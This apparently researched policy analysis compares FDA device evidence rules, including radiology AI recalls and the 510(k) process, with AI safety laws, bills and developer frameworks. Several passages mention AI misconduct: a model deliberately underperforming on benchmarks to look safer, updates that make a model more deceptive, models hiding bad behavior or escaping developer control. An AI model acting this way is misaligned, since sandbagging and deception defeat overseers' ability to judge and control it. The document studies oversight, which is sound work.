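The 2.1 percent recall rate for standalone software could mean that it is safer than hardware, or that its faults are harder to see. A patient feels the shock when a heart lead breaks, but a tumor that a program misses may go unnoticed because the scan looks normal.

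AI software can also perform worse over time even if it doesn't change. Windecker and colleagues write that this can happen when the mix of patients shifts or when the hospital replaces or updates its scanners. In either case, the program receives images unlike those it was trained on.

Suppose a hospital screens 4,000 women a year for breast cancer, and 20 of them have it. Its software flags 18 of the 20, but after the hospital buys a new scanner, it flags only 16. Two more women each year are wrongly told they are clear. Their cancers may be found a year or two later, and each will look like an ordinary screening miss. Even if someone checked every case, the hospital could easily attribute the drop to chance, because software that still caught 90 percent of cancers would flag 16 or fewer in about one year out of eight.

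The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) warned in a comment to the FDA that failures in radiology AI "may be silent." The recalls that happen tend to involve faults that a software company knows how to recognize. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) found that makers gave a software cause for 46 percent of AI device recalls, compared with 9 percent for 510(k) devices in general and 39 percent for other software-related devices. By this measure, AI devices fail much like ordinary software. However, the most common label, "software design," covers both a programming bug and a neural network that misreads scans.

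A maker may also fix a fault with a routine update. Lee and colleagues excluded updates that the maker did not label as recalls, so their count would not include faults fixed this way.

Silent faults could also distort the comparison between tested and untested devices by making untested ones look better in recall data than they are. If a study found that a program caught 90 percent of cancers, a hospital can check the program's performance against that figure. Without such a figure, the hospital is less likely to notice a decline, complain and set off a recall.

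### Updating a device without a new clearance

The usual remedy for declining accuracy is to retrain the software on newer scans. If each retrained version needed its own 510(k), a maker might leave a deteriorating program unchanged rather than wait months for each decision.

A predetermined change control plan lets a device's maker release planned updates without a new submission to the FDA each time. The maker describes the updates it intends to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and about a tenth of the AI devices it cleared in 2025 had one, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs.

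A plan for the breast cancer software might allow retraining once a year, as long as each new version catches at least 90 percent of the cancers in a set of 2,000 scans that the developers never see. The maker still has to produce evidence, but the FDA judges the method in advance and doesn't review each result before release.

To prevent the drift that Feng and colleagues found in their simulations, a plan needs a fixed standard like the 90 percent. The test scans also need replacing now and then, because otherwise the software could keep passing tests on old images while getting worse on the ones hospitals now produce.

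### A request to skip the 510(k)

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, petitioned the FDA to conditionally exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review. They included programs that detect or diagnose suspicious findings and programs that move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Under the proposal, a company that already had clearance for one such product could have launched similar ones without review if it monitored them after sale.

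The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, gives its main reasons:

- Success with one product doesn't show that a company will develop the next one properly. A new disease may need different experts, different data and a different way of establishing the right answer.
- For one product code, the FDA had put every 510(k) submission over several years on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. Many came from companies that already had a similar product on the market.
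- Radiologists can't reliably spot the software's mistakes. After a screening mammogram, a doctor often needs a biopsy to learn whether the software was right.
- The petition let companies judge the risk and write their own monitoring plans, with no way for the FDA to assess those plans.

Most of the 45 or more public comments opposed the exemption. The American College of Radiology's *HHS Rejects Former Secretary 510(k) Exemption Proposals* (2021) describes an earlier government plan to exempt much of the same software. The Biden administration withdrew that plan in April 2021.

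Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* draws the opposite lesson from the submissions on hold. If every applicant falls short, including experienced ones, the FDA may be asking for the wrong thing. Both readings are possible, because we can't tell from the share of submissions on hold whether the extra data ever changed a decision or led a maker to fix its software.

The company's more specific complaint is that the FDA often wants a study in which several radiologists read the same set of cases with and without the software, which is slow and expensive. Harrison.ai would rather test the software by itself and rely on doctors to check its answers. That is reasonable if doctors catch the mistakes. But if they tend to trust the software, testing it alone would not show that they miss its mistakes, and the FDA's point about mammograms suggests that doctors often have no quick way to check.

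Delay also deprives patients of useful tools. Harrison.ai says that its software can look for more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray, but its nine US clearances cover only 13 uses across chest X-rays and brain scans. It also points out that the FDA doesn't systematically track how often companies remove features in response to its feedback, so nobody knows how many useful functions American patients go without. Similarly, under the least-burdensome rules, the FDA keeps no count of the evidence it decided not to request. Harrison.ai proposed letting makers raise a "Least Burdensome" flag before they commit to an expensive study.

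### Advice software that the FDA no longer checks

Three months before it refused the petition, the FDA loosened its policy on another kind of software, clinical decision support, which gives doctors recommendations about a patient. Federal law does not treat it as a medical device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

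In 2022 the FDA said that such software had to offer several options to escape regulation. The aim was to avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a computer suggests, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Issues Updated Guidance Loosening Regulatory Approach to Certain Digital Health Tools*. The FDA relaxed this position in guidance issued on January 6, 2026. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only one is "clinically appropriate." When the FDA chooses not to enforce these rules, it doesn't expect the maker to apply for review or even to register the product (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

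The FDA also removed the guidance's discussion of automation bias and decisions that doctors must make quickly, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports. On the same day, the agency withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026).

There is a good case for the change. Some emergencies have only one right treatment, and requiring software to list inferior alternatives would help nobody. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that many people also thought the 2022 policy went beyond what Congress intended. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation."

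But the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate," so the maker initially decides whether its own product qualifies. The agency also issued the guidance without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* adds that the FDA had defended some of the abandoned positions a year earlier.

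The January guidance and the April refusal rest on different views of how well doctors catch a computer's mistakes. They aren't strictly inconsistent, because the petition covered programs that read images, while the guidance covers advice whose basis a doctor can review. But a doctor can check why a program recommends a drug in ten minutes and probably can't in thirty seconds, and the new guidance no longer takes the doctor's available time into account.

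Makers of software covered by the new policy no longer have to show anything before sale, and the FDA would have to find out for itself that a product was harmful. Products sold without FDA authorization also won't appear on the agency's list of authorized AI devices, which both recall studies used as their starting point. If a growing share of medical AI is sold this way, future studies that start from the list will cover less of it.

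### Plans for generative AI

The FDA has not decided how to regulate devices built on generative AI. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In the paper, the FDA suggests ranking devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong answer would be. A chatbot that explains a test result would rank low on independence, while a system that orders drugs by itself would rank high on both measures.

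The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two scales to set how much evidence a maker must provide. It also warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay useful products and discourage investment.

Many of these devices will depend on a general-purpose model from another company, and the device maker may know little about how that company trained it. The FDA has proposed that model developers send the agency this information in confidential files, as Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) explains. Drug regulation has a similar arrangement, which lets a gel capsule supplier tell the FDA what the capsule contains without telling the drug company. Filing would be voluntary, and if a developer declined, the FDA would have to judge the device from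 whatever information its maker could supply.

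## What AI laws and bills require developers to prove

A separate set of laws and pending bills applies to companies that build general-purpose AI models, including models that medical software may rely on. The main proposals in Congress are the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. None had become law by December 4, 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. The AI company Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill.

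When nobody has evidence that a product is safe or unsafe, it must stay off the market if the maker bears the burden of proof, but can be sold if the government does. Under several AI laws, a company can release a model without showing that it is safe but must publish what it did to check.

| Law or bill | Who must prove what | How much is enough | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024 text), high-risk systems | Maker, that the system meets the act's requirements | Remaining risk must be acceptable, with no fixed level | The maker for most listed uses, an outside body for many regulated products | Before sale, with monitoring afterward |
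| EU AI Act (2024 text), most capable general-purpose models | Developer, that it has assessed and reduced serious risks | No fixed level | The EU's AI Office | Before and after release, without prior approval |
| US executive order, December 2025 | Nothing | None set | Nobody | Does not apply |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer discloses, and the state must prove a violation | The developer's own published plan | State officials | Report at release, incidents afterward |
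| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Largest developers, that their safeguards are adequate | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers | At least every six months, without prior approval |
| MONITOR Act | Developer, that the model deserves approval | Enough to win federal approval | Private verifiers and a federal regulator | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developer, that the model meets federal standards | Standards the government sets | Government evaluators | Before internal use or release |
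| Anthropic's draft | Government, that the model is dangerous | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | A federal court | Before or after release |

### Europe lets most makers check themselves

The EU AI Act is the closest of these laws to device regulation. It sets strict duties for two groups of high-risk AI systems. The first is AI for listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and running power grids. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already requires outside inspectors to check, including many medical devices.

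Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records and make sure that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate enough for its purpose, but the act sets no minimum accuracy. Any risk that remains need only be acceptable.

Suppose a company builds a program that ranks job applicants. It tests the program on 5,000 old applications, decides the error rate is low enough, writes up the results and signs a declaration that the program complies. The company can then sell it. Regulators can later ask for the file and order changes or a withdrawal, but no outsider has to read it before sales begin. The company bears the burden of proof, as it would with a 510(k), but it also judges whether its own evidence is sufficient.

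Developers can assess their own systems for most of the listed uses. An outside body must assess systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, unless the developer fully follows official technical standards. An outside body must also assess software that reads mammograms, because medical device law already requires it.

The act's preamble justifies self-assessment partly on the grounds that product certifiers have limited experience with AI. An experienced elevator inspector may add little to a review of hiring software. But if makers test mainly to meet a requirement, as in Henry and Ottaviani's model, a maker that also decides when the requirement is met has little reason to look for unfavorable results.

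Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. They must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and an EU code of practice describes how they can do so. The AI Office can demand information and order a developer to restrict a model, but the developer doesn't need the office's permission to release it.

### What the European proposals would cut

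A lighter rule can cut paperwork, cut evidence or move the burden of proof. If a company may file one incident report instead of three, the change cuts only paperwork as long as the single report contains the same facts. Dropping a test cuts evidence. Allowing a product to be sold until a regulator proves it dangerous moves the burden of proof from the company to the regulator. Proposals often combine these changes and present them all as simplification.

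Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for listed high-risk uses were to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed delaying both sets of duties until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2, 2027, for listed uses and August 2, 2028, for regulated products.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. A company can't easily tell whether its hiring program is accurate enough before the standard defining accuracy is finished, and it might have to pay for the same work twice. Digital-rights groups objected that the plan would weaken protections people had been promised.

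A delay can also permanently reduce the evidence companies must produce. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If companies launch 100 hiring programs a year, a 16-month delay adds about 133 to the exempt group. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2030. American device law had a similar problem with products sold before 1976.

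A smaller part of the omnibus concerns makers who decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, perhaps because it only sorts files for a human to read. The 2024 text requires these makers to record their reasons and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed keeping the internal record but dropping the database entry. This would save little work and make it harder for outsiders to find the companies that had exempted themselves.

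In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties don't apply directly. Device makers would still need an outside review under EU device law, and the Commission could add AI requirements to that law later.

The complaint about duplicated duties is strong here, because both laws require risk management, technical records and monitoring after sale. A maker could end up describing the same hazard in two formats. But the AI Act adds rules on training data, automatic logs and human oversight. If a program fails on images from a scanner missing from its training data, a rule on training data is more likely to expose the gap than a general duty to manage risk. Merging the two files would reduce paperwork, but removing the AI rules before replacements exist could reduce the evidence that makers have to produce.

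Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can amend Commission proposals, so the final law may differ from the Commission's dates and details above.

### An order with less force than the device statute

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, calls for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" for AI. The wording resembles the device statute's "least burdensome," but the device provisions bind FDA reviewers by law, while the order mostly concerns how federal agencies should respond to state AI laws. It set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and asked officials to draft legislation that would override many of them.

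An executive order can't repeal a state law, and a later president can revoke it without Congress. This one also doesn't define how much evidence of safety is enough. If Congress adopted the phrase and applied it to every request from an AI regulator, the result would be much more like the device provisions.

Despite the phrase, the administration has asked for more. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. They also say the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release in effect formalizes the administration's current approach.

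### California and New York rely on the company's own plan

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

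The company does not have to show that its model is safe, and it can publish the report when it releases the model. To penalize the company, the state has to show that it broke its plan, misled the public or failed to report something.

Judging a company by its own plan gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in more than 5 percent of tests, and another sets its limit at 50 percent. If both release models that score 20 percent, only the first has broken its plan, although the models are equally dangerous. Publishing the plans partly counters this incentive, because customers and reporters can see that the second company chose a weak limit.

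New York's legislature originally went further than California's, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended version dropped the ban and came much closer to California's law, although it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Without the ban, a company can obey the law without first satisfying itself that a release is reasonably safe.

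Both states' laws came after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill's critics had objected especially to making developers liable for harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that companies should adopt and publish safety plans. That may have been the most that legislators could pass at the time, and it does give regulators something to enforce. In a joint letter with groups including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued that disclosure will keep falling short without binding federal standards. The groups asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory and let the government set the safety rules.

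### The FRONTIER Act weighs benefits against catastrophe

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. By September it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill keeps the company's own safety plan but adds two kinds of outside check.

The first is an annual audit of whether a large developer followed its plan. The developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An auditor would catch a developer that didn't follow its plan, but not one whose plan required too little, although federal officials would set minimum requirements for the plans.

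The second check would require the very largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report to the government at least every six months. Safeguards would be good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent, because the expected harm is then less than the benefits. A verifier who puts the chance at 1 percent would accept the safeguards, and one who puts it at 3 percent would reject them. There is no record of past catastrophes to show which estimate is right, so the decision depends heavily on the verifier's judgment and on who supplied the estimate of benefits.

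Under the bill, a verifier can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. FDA reviewers under the least-burdensome provisions face more formal pressure against asking for too much. The developer is still the verifier's customer, so a verifier that wants its contract renewed may hesitate to raise problems. The bill tries to limit this with conflict-of-interest rules.

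None of this has to happen before a release. A company that launches a new model every two months could launch three between verification reports. It would have to publish its own risk assessment for each one, but could wait until the launch to do so. Companies may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The government can stop a model only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients, a publication that supports the bill.

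The definition of catastrophe also leaves out some serious harms. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a model helped 200 poisoners kill one person each, the deaths would not meet the 50-person threshold because they came from separate incidents. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier draft from June had no single-incident requirement.

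#### Who escapes the stricter checks

Rep. Obernolte's office quotes a supporter who says the bill lets smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape." A startup can't spread the cost of an audit over billions in sales, and most small companies don't train models anywhere near the frontier.

The July text measures size by both revenue and spending on AI over three years. It requires the licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A company that spent $30 billion on AI but had only $4 billion in revenue would need the annual audit but not the verifier, even if its model were the most capable in the world. The exemption excuses such a company from supplying evidence about a dangerous model, even though it could easily afford to.

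The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds by regulation, including the amount of computing that makes a model a frontier model, but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if ordinary companies start training large models that pose no great danger. But better training methods could let a smaller model match what once required a much larger one, and Congress would then have to pass another law to cover it.

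Other parts of the bill really are paperwork. To operate a frontier model, a large developer must file its name, addresses, main owners and contact details, and it pays $10,000 for each day it is late. The government would know just as much about whether the model is safe if that form were simpler.

Trahan released a revised bill in November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the bill adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that autonomously trains more powerful successors. The bill relies on independent verifiers too, but has no binding federal safety standards.

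### Two bills that require a check before release

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would do much of the checking. Of the three federal bills, it most resembles premarket approval for medical devices. The conditions for approval would determine how strong the evidence must be, and approval based on easy tests could provide less assurance than a demanding audit after release.

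The draft SAFE AI Act, backed by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would require AI models to meet government standards. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the companies' own staff. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use.

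Under the draft, developers would bear the burden of proof but would not produce all the evidence. Unlike the FDA, the government evaluators would run tests themselves, so a company would have less control over which results the regulator sees. The government would need enough skilled staff to evaluate several companies' models at once. With too few, it could delay useful models or approve them after a hurried review.

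Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. As in Shavell's model, the threat of a lawsuit deters developers least when the damages would exceed the company's assets, as they would in the disasters that worry legislators most.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once. During those 18 months, the government could stop a model it believed was dangerous but would have few of the new test results to support that belief. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills and the delay its biggest problem.

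The industry objected to outside checks before either bill. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, who warned that audits and data sharing in the June draft of the FRONTIER Act could put trade secrets at risk. An evaluator who sees how a model works could leak valuable information. Confidentiality rules can reduce that risk while keeping the test. The July text tries to do this by letting companies restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on company premises.

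### Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let a model stay on the market unless the government persuaded a federal court to block it. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

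Who bears the burden of proof can decide a case even when everyone agrees on the evidence. Suppose testers believe there is a 30 percent chance that a new model could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus. A regulator that had to be satisfied that the model was safe would refuse to approve its release, while a judge who had to be persuaded that the model probably had this ability would allow it. A judge might instead decide that a 30 percent chance is itself an imminent risk, but under this draft any remaining doubt favors release.

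Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

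Outside evaluators would examine companies periodically and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. As in the FRONTIER Act, companies could pay their evaluators, but the evaluators would certify themselves instead of needing a license. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Commerce couldn't set standards for the evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

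The best argument for the draft is that officials could abuse a power to block models. Hashim writes that a capricious executive branch has targeted Anthropic, and involving a court would make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked. An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill's proposals "sensible policies," and Hashim says it has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

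A law can provide for court review and still let the government act first. The FDA can order a maker to stop distributing a dangerous device and hold the hearing afterward, without having to predict 50 casualties. An AI law could do the same and add a quick appeal to a judge. A company would lose some sales if the government turned out to be wrong, but people would not be exposed to the model during the appeal.

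After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested future proposals would address some of the other problems.

### One national rule or a minimum that states can exceed

Much of the argument for lighter AI rules is an argument for fewer sets of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who backs the original FRONTIER Act, praised it for setting clear, uniform safety standards in place of rules that differ by state.

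If California and New York require the same incident report by different deadlines, one national form and deadline would save lawyers' time and lose almost nothing. But if a state required an outside test before release, and a federal law replaced that requirement with a duty to publish a report, the company would save the cost of the test and nobody would have its results.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, drew stronger criticism for overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good.

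Opinion in Congress appears to have shifted since then. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would all let states keep stronger rules. Companies could then face different requirements in different states, which the December 2025 order was meant to prevent.

California may soon use that freedom. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom and published on November 18, 2026, recommended letting the state issue emergency shutdown orders and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature starting in January to carry out the recommendations.

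## Judging a new AI model by comparison with an earlier one

Developers of the most capable AI models already use something close to substantial equivalence. For example, the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a developer can do less for a new model because it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The European Commission notes that this chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

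### The European test, step by step

The developer needs a reference model, which serves as the predicate. A model can qualify if the developer has completed a full risk assessment of it, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. It can also qualify without that assessment if it went on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. Either way, the developer must know the model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and must have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

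The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer looks for ways the new model could cause serious harm and foresees none that differ materially from those of the reference model.
- On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks (quick standard tests), the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard a small gain in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk.
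- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk. Suppose a company already sells a large model that scores 62 on a biology test and 48 on a hacking test. The company then builds a cheaper model that scores 55 and 53. The cheaper model could count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, where it scores higher.

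For biological weapons, the company could then skip the independent outside evaluators it would otherwise need before release, and would not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model afterward. If the new model qualified on every risk, the company could also skip the six-monthly report updates that its most capable models otherwise need, and would not have to publish a summary of its risk report. It would still have to run its own evaluations and explain to the AI Office why the model met the conditions.

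The exemption therefore removes outside scrutiny more than it removes testing. This is a weakness because the third condition covers only differences the developer knows about, and outside evaluators are well placed to find the ones it missed. Outsiders could still test the public version as ordinary customers, but they would lose access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model can do once someone bypasses its safeguards.

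The code also contains a cruder comparison, which lets a developer skip the code's security measures for any model less capable than one anybody can download. This makes sense as a rule about theft, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it doesn't require the downloadable model to be safe.

### Stricter than the 510(k) in some ways and looser in others

In the 510(k) process, a new device can be compared with an earlier one, called a predicate, that nobody examined closely. An earlier AI model used as a reference normally needs a full assessment of its own, which closes this gap, the biggest in the device rule.

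The exception for models from before July 2025 resembles the treatment of devices from before 1976, but it probably matters less. A new frontier model would easily outscore any model from before July 2025, so it could not qualify by comparison with one. The exception mostly helps companies that release smaller, cheaper models.

The two tests also differ because a device maker tries to show that its product performs at least as well as the predicate, while an AI developer has to show that its model is no more capable of causing a particular harm than the earlier one. A big advance in ability therefore rules out the exemption for an AI model, but new technology rarely keeps a device off the 510(k) route.

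Under a limit on scores, a poor test result helps a model qualify, so a model that deliberately underperformed would look safer than it is. A benchmark that is too easy can also mislead. Two models might both answer 98 percent of the questions on a biology exam correctly, although only one could guide someone through months of laboratory work. The code tries to prevent both problems by requiring up-to-date tests and methods that draw out a model's full abilities.

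The code is also stricter than the device rules when a reference turns out to be unsafe. A device can still serve as a predicate after its maker voluntarily recalls it. Under the code, if a reference model loses its status, the developer relying on it has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped. That is still a long time to leave a doubtful model in use with reduced scrutiny.

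The code is much looser than the FDA's rules about who judges the comparison. An FDA reviewer has to accept it before a company can sell a device, whereas an AI developer judges its own comparison and sends its report to the AI Office by the day of release. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer has sent an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

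### When developers promise a full assessment

The three leading US developers have their own safety frameworks, which overlap with the code but use different triggers.

| Developer | What prompts a new assessment | When comparison can be enough | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | First outside release of a new frontier model | Later versions without a material gain in ability that could undermine the earlier safety case | Google |
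| Anthropic | A report on all its public models every three to six months, plus extra analysis of a significantly more capable model | Releases between reports that are not significantly more capable | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Release of a model its framework covers, or good reason to doubt the earlier assessment | Updates that don't materially change a model's risks | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

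Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest rule for updates. After a round of further training, Google compares the new version with the last fully assessed one, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Because both conditions concern capability, an update that made a model more likely to deceive people, but no more capable, would not trigger a full assessment under this rule.

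Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every release, and can analyze similar models together. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than every model covered by its published risk analyses. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy as current on December 2.

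OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites the European provision. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It may decide not to if a model is "similarly safe or safer" or if its capabilities "have not materially changed." The code's wording is narrower, allowing a company to skip an update only if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and what it can access have not changed at all. OpenAI's document is a public summary, so the company may apply the stricter version. OpenAI also promises an update whenever it has good reason to think its earlier safety case no longer holds.

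At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model is different enough to need more work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of Google's framework, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of that document.

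Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls "highly capable" a very high bar. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can also request a review of any report. Anthropic has already let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, review part of one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. An experienced outsider with access to private data can therefore disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a threshold it set, and a developer that skips outside evaluation will not hear about such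 disagreements.

### Comparison with a competitor's model

Developers also compare their models with those of other companies. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider what other public models can do. If a similarly capable model with few safeguards is already available, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk.

Releasing an AI model because it is no more dangerous than an earlier one resembles clearing a poor blood warmer because its predicate, the older device it was compared with, was just as bad. The reasoning can be correct for a single release, since holding back one model does little good if criminals can use another. But if four companies each sell a model with weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that criminals could use the other three instead, and the total risk stays high.

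Anthropic uses the same kind of reasoning, with conditions. If a comparison with competitors is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

### Putting one argument through the FDA's test

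Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers it very unlikely that the models it covers have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of the four reasons given is Anthropic's experience with its own earlier models. The other three concern experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the new models, and its tests of them.

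Here is how the argument from experience would fare in a 510(k) review:

| The FDA's question | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|
| Is there a valid predicate? | Anthropic relies on its earlier models as a group. The FDA would want one model that matches on both use and technology. |
| Is the intended use the same? | Only partly, if Anthropic lets newer models do more of its own research without supervision. |
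| Is the technology the same? | Not entirely. Anthropic examines the training of the new models as a separate question. |
| Do the differences raise new safety questions? | Perhaps. An older model may have been too weak to hide bad behavior, and a newer one may not be. |
| Do the data show equivalence? | Experience with older models can't show this. Anthropic's tests of the new models are the relevant data. |

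If the older models were much weaker, the argument would probably fail at the fourth question, and the FDA would then want evidence about the new model itself. Anthropic provides some of this evidence by testing the new model directly, and experience with earlier models only supplements those tests. Anthropic therefore relies less on the comparison than a 510(k) applicant would.

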